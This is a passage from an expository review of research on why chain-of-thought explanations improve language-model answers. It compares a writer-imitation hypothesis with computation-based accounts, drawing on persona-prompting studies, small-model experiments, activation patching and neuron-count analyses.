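Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Another model graded their answers to conversational questions about reasoning, coding and science. Every persona improved the scores, and expert personas did no better than randomly chosen ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the longer prompt strengthened the chain of thought and that the persona's identity hardly mattered. The result counts against expertise as the cause of the gain, but it doesn't establish that extra computation was the cause.

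An expert persona can also make a response sound more expert without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, and a second model graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. With the best method of choosing an expert role, the average grade for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01. The responses became longer, with more caveats and technical terms. A model grader may miss factual errors, so the accuracy grades are weaker evidence than scores on questions with known answers.

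### What a null result says about the writer hypothesis

Even if the writer hypothesis is true, telling a model that it is an expert might have little effect, because the model may already imitate one. In the earlier invented example, careful writers are right 90% of the time, careless writers 40%, and a base model that imitates a mixture of them 50%. A prompt that made the base model always imitate a careful writer would therefore add 40 points to its accuracy. Suppose that assistant training has already raised the probability of imitating a careful writer to 95%. The assistant is then right 87.5% of the time, and a perfect persona prompt could add only 2.5 points.

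But this defence also limits what the writer hypothesis can explain. If persona prompts fail because the assistant already imitates nearly as good a writer as it can, an explanation can't help much by suggesting a better one either. Yet Lanham and colleagues found that explanations do help assistants on AQuA, and a defender who accepts this premise can't credit a better writer for that gain.

Distinguishing expertise from care avoids this contradiction. A professor who has to answer on the spot may do worse than a student with time to work. A request for a direct answer may suggest haste even when the prompt calls the writer an expert. The statement "You are an expert" may also be weak evidence because anyone can write it, while a careless writer can't easily produce a page of correct steps. Existing studies mostly vary the stated expertise, so they leave this narrower hypothesis about care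 largely untested.

Base models would suit these tests better, because nobody has trained them to play one competent character. Researchers would still have to guess which kinds of writers a large base model learned from, but they could avoid this by training a small model on texts whose sources they know.

### Arguments inside a chain of thought

The chains of thought of reasoning models often read like a discussion, with questions, objections and remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this partly explains why these models do well. In their view, a reasoning model implicitly simulates an exchange among several people with different personalities and expertise, and longer computation alone doesn't explain its success. This is a variant of the writer hypothesis in which the model imitates a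 group.

Kim and colleagues collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a natural pair because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and trained R1 to reason by reinforcement learning. They also compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary assistant from the same family. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted conversational behaviours in each chain.

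DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to pose a question and answer it, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger. R1's chains also contained more of these behaviours on harder problems.

Kim and colleagues adjusted these figures for length by including the logarithm of a chain's length in a regression, along with a separate term for each problem. They did not pair chains of equal length. If R1 seldom writes as briefly as V3 on the same problem, the adjustment relies on an assumed relationship between length and behaviour. The regression also measures only how often the behaviours occur, so it can't establish that they make the answers more accurate.

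Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational wording improves answers by steering a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had been trained on R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". About two-thirds of the texts that activated it were conversations. They added this feature to the model's activations at every token while it worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

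| Steering with the surprise feature | Accuracy on Countdown |
|---|---|
| Subtracted | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Added | 54.8% |

Adding the feature caused a large gain in accuracy and increased all four conversational behaviours that Kim and colleagues had counted. But randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy, on average, only about four points more than random features not associated with conversation. Most of the large gain therefore seems to depend on something more specific than a conversational style.

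Surprise could help by making the model check its work. The steered model compared its results with the target almost six more times per chain, and it also went back and tried other approaches more often. This helps in Countdown because a player who notices a failed combination can try another one. In a statistical model of the pathways, Kim and colleagues attribute a little over a fifth of the effect to checking and similar strategies. The rest is a "direct" effect, which means only that their counts of those strategies don't account for it, so it could include further computation that the counts missed.

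Kim and colleagues then trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rewarding it for correct Countdown answers and the right format, but not for conversation. Over 250 training steps its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it wrote more questions and conflicting views. At step 40 it listed combinations mechanically, but by step 120 it wrote "we" and remarked "Again no luck" after a failure. Shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to find the answer with fewer of them.

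In a further experiment, researchers first trained models to imitate either conversations or monologues about the same problems, with the same correct answers, and then trained them further using rewards. At step 40, Qwen models that had started with conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for those that had started with monologues. The difference was larger for a small Llama model, whose accuracy at step 150 was 40% after conversations and 18% after monologues. Qwen models that skipped the imitation stage eventually caught up with those that had started with conversations.

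Both groups saw the same problems and answers, so the experiment shows that the form of the early examples matters. But conversations and monologues can differ in more than the number of speakers. A conversation shows the model doubts, rejected ideas and changes of plan, while the sample monologue moves from one correct statement to the next. A monologue with the same dead ends and checks would be a fairer control.

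### From conversational wording to simulated people

The claim about a simulated group depends on how Kim and colleagues counted its members. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the perspectives in each chain, fill in a short personality questionnaire for each one and assign every word to a speaker. In the chain for one chemistry problem, it identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker. The perspectives in R1's chains differed from one another more than those in V3's did in agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to worry), but less in conscientiousness.

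Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimate of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86, where 1 is perfect), and in debates with two speakers it assigned 82% of the words to the right person. But every debate had between two and eight participants, so the test couldn't measure how often Gemini mistakes one person who keeps changing their mind for several people, which is the error that matters for a chain of thought.

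The internal evidence also leaves open whether the model is simulating a person. When Kim and colleagues added the surprise feature, the model activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even after they controlled for the chain's length. One of these features responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration, but it would do so whether the model was simulating a frustrated person or had just learned that such expressions tend to come before a useful correction.

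Kim and colleagues leave open whether the chains are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. This matters for the writer hypothesis because, if the model predicts what a group of people would say, who the speakers are should affect the answer. A direct test would change only the speakers' names or descriptions and keep every step and check the same. If accuracy stayed the same, the useful part would be the checks, which the computation hypothesis also explains.

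### Whose mistakes does the model make?

A model's wrong answers could distinguish the hypotheses better than its accuracy, because every hypothesis predicts that explaining raises accuracy. If an explanation makes the model imitate a different kind of person, the model's remaining mistakes should shift toward those such people make.

Training can change which kind of writer a model imitates. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. That number was right for part of the nineteenth century, and too little processing is unlikely to have produced it. The model seems to have treated the old names as evidence about when the writer lived. Supporting the writer hypothesis would require similar evidence that writing an explanation changes which writer the model imitates, even when its weights stay the same.

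Cognitive reflection tests are poorly suited to these experiments because the imitation and computation hypotheses predict the same change in answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People who answer quickly often say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If a model says 10 cents when it answers directly and 5 cents after explaining, it could have switched from imitating hasty writers to imitating careful ones. But anyone who writes down that the ball costs *x* and the bat *x* + 1 will probably get the right answer, because the steps lead to 5 cents. The question is also so famous that a model may remember the answer.

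A more useful comparison would use two groups whose mistakes differ for reasons unrelated to written steps. Suppose that when doctors get certain medical questions wrong, they choose option B 70% of the time, while other people who get them wrong choose option C 70% of the time. If a model's wrong answers moved from C to B when it explained first, it would be making the mistakes doctors make. Looking only at wrong answers keeps the general rise in accuracy from affecting the comparison. The explanations would still need checking, because one that mentioned a fact pointing to B could cause the same shift even if the model weren't imitating a doctor.

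According to Marks and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse at the same time. The panicky words may have led the model to predict the poor choices of a panicking player. But a difficult position in the game could also have caused both the panic and the poor choices. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to keep the position the same and change only the emotional wording.

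Step-by-step prompting can also make a model's answers more biased, as Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2022. This is evidence against a simple version of the writer hypothesis, in which an explanation always leads the model to imitate a more careful person, because a careful person should rely less on stereotypes. In a looser version, the explanation could lead the model to imitate someone looking for reasons to justify a prejudice. In the stored-results account, the model writes down a biased assumption and then reasons from it. A researcher could distinguish the two by deleting the biased assumption and leaving the rest of the explanation in place. If the answer were still biased, imitation of a prejudiced writer would be a plausible cause.

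## Small models trained on data whose sources are known

Researchers can generate training text themselves and train a small model on it from scratch, so that they know exactly which sources the model has learned to imitate. They can then check whether the model identifies a source and answers as that source would. The drawback is that such text is far simpler than human writing.

### Inferring the source from the prompt

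The formula for a mixture of writers assumes that a model infers from the text so far what kind of source produced it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of inference mathematically, in order to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, GPT-3 can continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

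In this theory, a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, determines how one token follows another in each training document. A perfect predictor of such text averages over the concepts that could have produced the prompt, just as the earlier formula averages over writers.

Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of 1%, and each example in the prompt is three times as likely under it as under the alternatives. Its probability is then 71% after five examples and 99.8% after ten.

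But a prompt differs from an ordinary document. A biography usually moves from someone's nationality to their occupation, while the prompt moves to another person's name. If each unnatural jump halved the odds of the right concept, an example would multiply those odds by only 1.5, and ten examples would bring the probability to 37%. If each jump cut the odds by more than a factor of three, further examples would make the right concept less likely. Xie and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough examples, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one, provided the evidence that distinguishes the right concept outweighs the mismatch between prompts and documents.

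They also trained networks on a small artificial dataset. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the ability to learn from a prompt depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. Larger networks did better even when they predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

The results support the kind of inference that the writer hypothesis needs, but they don't test whether an explanation makes a model infer a better writer, because no concept in this work is more careful or accurate than another.

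### Examples that include steps

In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Hu and colleagues who tested expert personas) extended this type of analysis to prompts whose examples contain written steps. In their theory, the hidden source is a task, such as doubling a country's calling code. Their prompt explained that the US has code 1, so the answer is 2, and later asked about Japan. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162, but failed when the examples gave only the final answers. Many rules could connect the US with 2, and stating the calling code eliminates most of them.

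A perfectly trained model provably averages over the possible tasks, weighting each by its probability given the examples. With *n* examples, the error from misjudging the task shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ*n*), where λ measures how clearly the examples distinguish the right task from others. Including steps can't increase the average error over all tasks, but uninformative steps can increase the error on a particular task.

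One test gave GPT-4 equations in which each city stands for its longitude, so Paris + Beijing = 118. After ten examples without steps, GPT-4 solved 59.5% of 200 new equations. Examples with full steps raised this to 81.5%, but examples whose steps gave true but irrelevant demographic facts about the cities lowered it to 2.5%. A simple version of the writer hypothesis doesn't predict such a large drop, because accurate facts aren't an obvious sign of an ignorant writer. The model may have calculated with the wrong numbers.

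Hu, Zhang and colleagues also trained 12-layer models from scratch on tasks that turn a list of ten numbers, **x**, into one number:

answer = **v** · ReLU(**Wx**)

The weights **W** and **v** stay fixed within a task, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One model learned from examples that included ReLU(**Wx**), an intermediate result that differs from question to question. Another learned from examples that included **v**, which describes the source and is the same for every question in a task. Including the intermediate result improved accuracy a lot, but including **v** improved it only slightly.

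This seems to favour stored results over inference about the source. However, the intermediate results in the examples also reveal **W**, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues think learning this part of the formula is the main difficulty. The intermediate results could therefore help both by identifying the task and by shortening the calculation.

Real models also don't always average in this ideal way. Falck and colleagues (2024), cited by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, found that commercial models such as GPT-3.5 violate a consistency condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet. Because of this violation, a model's own steps could, on average, raise the probability it gives to a careful writer, which would be impossible if its predictions were consistent. Hu, Zhang and colleagues reply that their theorems apply to models trained on text from their assumed process, which may not be true of commercial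 models.

### Reliable and unreliable agents

The closest controlled test of the writer hypothesis uses sources that differ in how often they are right. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) invented agents, generated equations for them, and trained a four-layer transformer on the equations. Each line names an agent and then gives its equation, as in "A | 3 op 2 = 5".

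Each operator has a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning is addition and the false one subtraction, 3 op 2 is truthfully 5 and untruthfully 1. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful agents at most 20%. The model saw some agents use all four operators and others use only three:

| Agents | First three operators | Fourth operator |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Truthful | Truthful |
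| C | Untruthful | Untruthful |
| D | Untruthful | Not in training |
| E and F | Mixed | Not in training |
| G | Truthful | Not in training |

Joshi and colleagues then gave the model equations in which agents D to G used the fourth operator. The model favoured the truthful answer for G and the untruthful one for D, but its results for E and F were less consistent. G never used this operator in the training data, so the model must have generalised from G's resemblance to A and B.

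In a second version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two of the four operators, and these pairs overlapped little, so no agent was reliable overall. The model still saw true answers for every operator, but it no longer generalised clearly. It favoured the untruthful answer for G, because the agent most similar to G was untruthful on the fourth operator. Models can thus learn a general category of reliable source, but only if the training text contains sources that are reliable across subjects.

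Joshi and colleagues also examined how the model chose its answer. They trained probes, simple formulas that try to read information from a model's activations, at the equals sign. Depending on the agent, the probes recovered the truthful answer 92–100% of the time and the untruthful one 79–96% of the time. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation recovered that result at most 48% of the time. The model seems to have computed both answers and then picked one to suit the agent.

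The writer hypothesis similarly assumes that a model can already produce the right answer and that the writer it imitates determines whether it does. But Joshi and colleagues built this assumption into the experiment by making true and false answers equally hard to compute, whereas explanations often help with problems where the right answer takes more work than a hasty one.

The training text also contained no explanations, and each line named its agent. The experiment therefore shows that the identity of a source can change a small model's answers, but not that a model infers from careful steps that a source is more reliable.

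### When training never shows two things together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman argue that written steps can help because a text usually covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts state the climate of France's capital. A model that writes "Paris" first can combine two facts it knows well. This explanation involves neither a better writer nor a shortage of layers.

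Their theorem concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, and training shows only neighbouring pairs. Take three variables, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1:

- If A is 1, B is 1 with probability 0.9. If A is 0, B is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If B is 1, C is 1 with probability 0.8. If B is 0, C is 1 with probability 0.2.

To find how likely C is to be 1 when A is 1, we add up the two routes through B:

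0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The theorem assumes that training rewards the model for matching the data and pulls its predictions toward equal probabilities. For A and C, which never appear together, only that pull applies, so the model's direct answer is 0.5. Suppose the model gives 90% weight to the true probability and 10% to 0.5 for neighbouring pairs.

| Probability that | True value | Model's value |
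|---|---|---|
| B is 1, if A is 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C is 1, if B is 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| C is 1, if B is 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| C is 1, if A is 1 (direct) | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| C is 1, if A is 1 (through B) | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The last value is 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.23, or about 0.694. Going through B reduces the error from 0.24 to about 0.046. If the model gives weights *a* and *b* to the true probabilities of the two links, its answer through B gives weight *ab* to the true probability, so its error is (1 − *ab*) times the direct error. Here *ab* is 0.81, which leaves 19% of the error. The authors call the difference between the two errors the "reasoning gap" and prove that it exists for chains of any length.

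The proof assumes that the probabilities into each value and the probabilities out of it each add up to 1, as they do here. It also assumes that the model can represent any probabilities, so direct answers don't fail for lack of processing. One process generated all the text, so the model doesn't choose between good and bad writers either. The theorem is therefore about the training text. The written value of B matters, as in the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis, but here it matters because it connects facts that the model learned separately.

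Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on ten Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with set probabilities for how each depends on others. For each 100-variable net, they trained a ten-layer transformer on a million samples, most of which showed only a small group of neighbouring variables. They kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from ever appearing in the same sample, then asked the transformer for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other.

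The models were more accurate when they first wrote values for the intermediate variables. They did about as well choosing these variables themselves as when the researchers chose them. Writing the same number of irrelevant variables gave no improvement over answering directly, so extra positions alone weren't enough to raise accuracy. Direct answers were almost perfect for related pairs that did appear together in training, which suggests that the models had enough layers to answer such questions in one pass.

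In one control condition, training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, and writing steps hardly helped. In another, the neighbourhoods came from a different net, so variables that appeared together were mostly unrelated, and the models didn't reliably learn the links they needed. Steps help in this setting only if training shows closely related variables together.

Writing steps could also reduce the amount of training needed. A model trained on local samples reached its best accuracy with steps after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on complete samples, including the 25 pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy when answering directly.

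For unseen pairs, the trained models gave probabilities close to the target's overall frequency, not the equal probabilities the theorem assumes. For example, if A equals 1 in 70% of cases, C equals 1 in about 60% of cases, and a model would answer about 0.6 whatever the value of A. The paper doesn't explain this behaviour.

They also averaged over ten sets of steps for each question. With only one or two sets, the estimated probabilities were worse than direct ones, because they depended too much on which value of B the model happened to generate. In the example, a single set would give either 0.77 or 0.23. A chatbot usually writes only one explanation, so it can lose accuracy in the same way when the links are uncertain. The problem doesn't arise in arithmetic, where 4 × 6 is always 24.

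### Circuits that form when training includes steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, examined the internals of small models to see how training with intermediate steps changes them. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and trained eight-layer transformers on facts about them. If two of the facts were that Ada's employer is Northco and that Northco is in Leeds, a model would have to name the city of Ada's employer. Some models learned to answer "Leeds" directly, while others learned to write "Northco" first.

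Yao and colleagues showed all the models each fact individually but left some facts out of the two-step questions used in training. The models trained without written steps eventually learned to answer new questions of the kinds they had practised, but after millions of training updates they had still not learned to combine the facts they had seen only individually. The models trained with written steps were almost perfect on the practised kinds within about 4,000 updates, and they also improved substantially on the new combinations.

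Yao and colleagues traced the circuits by converting activations from the middle layers into predicted words and by replacing activations to see which ones affected the result. In the model without steps, the equivalent of "Northco" appeared at layer 5, which left three layers to find the city. In the model with steps, it appeared at layer 3 for kinds of question it had trained on and at layer 5 for new combinations. The model then wrote the word and looked up the city in the next pass, without using "Ada" or "employer" again.

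Yao and colleagues attribute the failure on new combinations to a mismatch between layers. An entity that the model works out in its middle layers has a different form from one that it reads in the text, so later layers can't always use it to look up another fact. When the model writes the entity's name, the name becomes ordinary input. This fits the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis.

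They also replaced the written word with a blank and ran the trained layers twice in a row. They could still read the correct final answer from the activations, so in this case a second round of processing was enough without the word.

Yao and colleagues show that training with steps can create a different circuit. But they compared models that had different training, and the circuit hypothesis concerns a single model, so we can't infer from their comparison whether a prompt switches on a different circuit.

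Training with steps helps small models generalise on some tasks but not others. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a model trained with steps reached 92% accuracy on sorting problems unlike those in its training data, compared with 18% for one trained without steps. On another task, models trained either way failed to generalise.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They also trained models from scratch, and found that chain of thought broke down when the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the prompt moved away from the training data. They argue that the models reproduce learned patterns instead of reasoning.

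Yao and colleagues' results limit this conclusion, because their models combined facts in ways absent from training once they had learned each fact and how to write the step connecting them. Almost any new input also differs greatly from the training data when a model has been trained on only one narrow kind of text. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, like Shao and Cheng's similar claim, does not explain how the steps change the answer.

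### From small models to large ones

Large models have to infer the writer from ordinary text, which has no label at the start of each line. Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an assistant built on a Meta model. They trained it on truthful answers to some questions from a test of common misconceptions, and its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same test rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary question-and-answer data produced no similar gain.

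The improvement may partly come from a shortcut of answering "no", which is often right on that test. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share, as judged by human raters, only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Further training also changes a model's weights, whereas writing an explanation does not.

The locality result is hard to test in large models for a different reason. Prystawski and colleagues knew exactly which variables had appeared together, but a large model's training text may contain the answer to a two-step question in some obscure document. A researcher with access to that text could compare questions that need the same number of steps but differ in how often their subjects appear together. If locality matters, explaining should help more when the subjects rarely appear together. However, the model might have memorised the answers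 to the more common questions, so the researcher would also have to check that no training document states the answer outright.

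## Recording and transplanting activations during an explanation

Yao and colleagues found that training can create new circuits in small models, and training a large model to reason can also create new attention heads. To test the circuit hypothesis, researchers instead compare two runs of the same model, one where it answers directly and one where it explains first.

### A transplant on the egg problem

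The main tool for comparing runs is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. For the egg problem, a researcher could write two prompts that both contain the question and end with "The answer is". Only one of them has "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." in between. Neither prompt contains the answer, because the model still has to add 11. The researcher then takes three steps:

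1. Run the model on the prompt with steps and store the output of every attention head at the last token, "is". Suppose the model gives 30 a probability of 90%.
2. Run the model on the prompt without steps. Suppose the probability of 30 is now 20%.
3. Run the prompt without steps again, but replace one head's output at "is" with the output stored for that head in the first run. The later layers continue from there. Suppose the probability rises to 50%.

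This transplant closed 30 of the 70 points between the two runs, or 43%. Repeating it for every head shows where the difference between the runs lies.

The rise to 50% doesn't show whether the head fetched 19 from the written steps or its output already contained the sum. In the extreme case, copying the top layer's whole output at the last token into the direct run would give exactly the same probabilities as the explained run, because the model predicts the next token from that output alone.

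One check is to copy activations from a different problem whose answer is 52. If the direct run moves toward 52, the activations carried a result. If it moves toward 30, the answer to the current problem, they carried something more general that helps the model solve it.

Copying a head's output in the other direction, from the direct run into the explained one, tests whether the explained run depends on that head's usual output. Zero-ablation is a cruder test that sets the head's output to zero. It can cause damage unrelated to the head's task, because later layers may never have received such an input in training.

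### The same circuit with better input

The runs differ because the model reads different text in each. An attention head has the same weights in both runs, so its output can differ only if its input does. In the egg problem, only the explained run's text contains the number 19.

Suppose the model uses the same adding circuit in both runs, but the circuit works better when 19 is in the text. The circuit's activations would still differ between the runs, and copying them from the explanation run into the direct run would still help. The stored-results version of the computation hypothesis predicts both findings, so neither is evidence that explaining makes the model use a different circuit.

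### Several routes to one answer

In *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Dutta, Singh and colleagues traced how Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model writes a chain of thought. They used fictional ontologies, or invented systems of categories. For example, a prompt might contain the statements "Every zorp is a blick", "Every blick is loud" and "Max is a zorp". The model can't have memorised whether Max is loud, so it has to work this out from the prompt.

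They found several pathways that produce the answer in parallel, taking it from the question and from the steps already written. They also found that the layers' role changes around the middle of the model. In the lower half, the activations mostly reflect associations learned in training, and attention heads move information between related terms such as "Max" and "zorp". In the upper half, the activations reflect the text in the context window, and other heads write the answer.

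This break is between the lower and upper layers within one forward pass, not between direct answering and explaining. Pan and colleagues cite the early-layer heads when discussing how chain of thought changes a model's internal computation. But a model that answers directly also has to connect Max with zorps, and it may use the same heads. The pathways that read the written steps are evidence that the model uses what it has written. They have no counterpart in direct answering because there are no steps to read.

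### Copying activations into a direct answer

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features instead of whole components. They used two Pythia base models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers and the other with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each model received GSM8K questions either alone or after three worked examples with detailed steps.

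They recorded the layer 2 activations at the last token of each prompt and used sparse autoencoders to turn them into feature strengths. They then replaced between 2 and 128 feature strengths in the bare-question run with those from the run with worked examples, starting with the features that differed most. They tested up to 1,000 questions and measured the change in the right answer's log probability.

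| Model | Features per activation | Change in log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4 | Falls to about −8 |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | Falls to about −3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | +2.5 with two features, about +1.8 with many |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | +3.2 with two features, about +2.4 with many |

With natural logarithms, a change of +2.5 makes the right answer about 12 times as probable, but it could still be very unlikely. For example, a probability of one in a million would rise to about one in 80,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that features from chain-of-thought prompts transfer only in a large enough model. But a model with 70 million parameters probably solves almost none of these problems even with worked examples, so it may have nothing useful to transfer.

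The different-text objection is especially strong here. The longer prompt contains explanations of three other questions but none of the question being asked, and the recording is made before the model writes anything, so the experiment measures the effect of worked examples rather than of an explanation. The copied features could encode only that a solution comes next, which might make every number more likely, including the right one. Checking whether wrong numbers also become more likely would test this.

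Transplanting randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than transplanting the features that differed most. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Another possible cause is that they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. The 17th feature in one need not correspond to the 17th in the other, so swapping strengths between autoencoders by feature number would mix unrelated features. They don't make clear whether the swaps crossed from one autoencoder to the other.

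They also report that the larger model's features were easier to interpret with worked examples. A second model wrote a label for each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. It averaged 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are so close to zero that the labels predicted almost nothing.

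Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied activations from explanations that a model had written itself. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP benchmark. The model solved 21 problems after writing steps and 10 when it answered directly.

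Useful activations could arise at any point in an explanation, so Dura and colleagues copied each attention head's output at each token of the explanation into the direct run, just after "The answer is". They grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as numbers, nouns and verbs, and for each group picked the three heads whose transplants worked best. Copying one head's output at a time made no meaningful difference, so they copied the outputs of all the chosen heads together.

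They measured success in two ways. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities, *p* and *q*:

½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the average of *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with no token in common. The average distance between the direct and explained runs was 0.387, and the transplants reduced it to 0.242.

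The second measure uses the margin *M*, which is the model's raw score for the right token minus its highest score for any other token:

recovery = (*M*(patched) − *M*(direct)) / (*M*(explained) − *M*(direct))

If the margin for 30 in the egg problem is −1 in the direct run, 3 in the explained run and 1 after a transplant, the recovery is 2/4, or half of the difference. Dura and colleagues apply both measures only to the first token of the answer, which may be just the first digit of a longer number.

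The effects varied widely. On one subtraction problem, the probability of the target token rose from 8% to 75%, and on another it fell from 24% to 2.5%. Activations from a different problem also brought the direct run closer to the explained one, though less on average, while random activations did not. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable signals as well as details specific to the problem. On one multiplication problem, activations from the same problem lowered the target's probability from 43% to 5%, while those from another problem raised it to 57%.

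The method of choosing heads inflates these results. For each problem, the reported result is the combined effect of heads picked because their transplants moved that same problem toward the explained run. The random activations went through a similar selection, but with only one random draw per head, while an explanation supplied activations from every token. Choosing the heads on some problems and testing them on others would remove this advantage.

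### Disabling the same heads in both runs

The circuit hypothesis predicts that some components matter a lot when the model explains first and hardly at all when it answers directly. Dura and colleagues came close to testing this by zero-ablating the chosen heads in both kinds of run. They also tried bare equations such as "14 + 312 =". The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved when they chose the heads by the first measure.

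| Heads disabled | Bare equation | Direct answer | Answer after steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen with the problem's own activations | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen with another problem's activations | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chosen with random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Picked at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

This seems at first to support the circuit hypothesis. When the model explained first, disabling the heads chosen using the problem's own activations made it fail twelve more problems than disabling random heads did. When it answered directly, the difference was only one problem.

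But the run with an explanation had far more chances to fail, because Dura and colleagues disabled heads at every token the model wrote. If this spoiled 2% of tokens, and one spoiled token ruined the answer, a 30-token explanation would escape damage only 55% of the time, compared with 98% for a one-token answer. The damaged model also mixed in material from the worked example or failed to write "The answer is". These failures suggest that the heads help the model write an explanation, but they don't show that the model calculates differently once the steps are there. Giving the model ready-made steps and disabling the heads only at the answer would test the calculation separately from the writing.

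The model also solved only ten problems by answering directly before any heads were disabled. Disabling randomly picked heads made it fail five of them. Disabling the chosen heads instead made it fail only one more, which is too small a difference to show whether those heads matter for direct answers.

Disabling the selected heads reduced the number of bare equations the model got right from eleven to three, while disabling randomly picked heads left it at eleven. The selected heads therefore seem to help with ordinary arithmetic too, which is evidence against a circuit reserved for explanations. Dura and colleagues accept that these heads aren't specific to chain of thought. Heads chosen with random activations were also important to the model, so some of the selected heads may just be easily disturbed.

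Chen and colleagues also copied features in the opposite direction, from the bare-question run into the run with worked examples. In the larger model, this had little effect when they used the smaller autoencoder. With the larger autoencoder, they describe a rising curve but say it shows worsening performance, so the result is hard to interpret. They also point out that a model can have backup circuits that take over when a component fails, so disabling a component may do little harm even if the model normally relies on it.

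### Counting active neurons

Counting active neurons is simpler than patching, but it doesn't test what the neurons do. The neurons counted are the units of the feedforward networks, and a neuron is active if its output is above zero.

In *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) compared prompts with four examples that included reasoning steps to prompts with four examples that gave only answers. They tested four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of nine datasets. With steps, a larger share of neurons was active, but their average output was lower. The difference was clearest in the final layer. They suggest that chain of thought makes a model retrieve more of the knowledge it acquired in training.

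*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a partly different team, found a more mixed pattern in models with up to 70 billion parameters. When the models wrote out steps, fewer neurons were active in the final layers on tasks with open answers, such as GSM8K, but more were active on tasks with fixed options, such as AQuA and questions about whether a coin is still heads up. Yang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that steps narrow the search when any answer is possible and make the model consider each option more fully when there are only a few.

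On AQuA, Llama 3.1 70B's total fell from about 820,000 active neurons per token with answers only to 790,000 with steps, even though its later layers became more active. The two papers used different models, numbers of questions and measures, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

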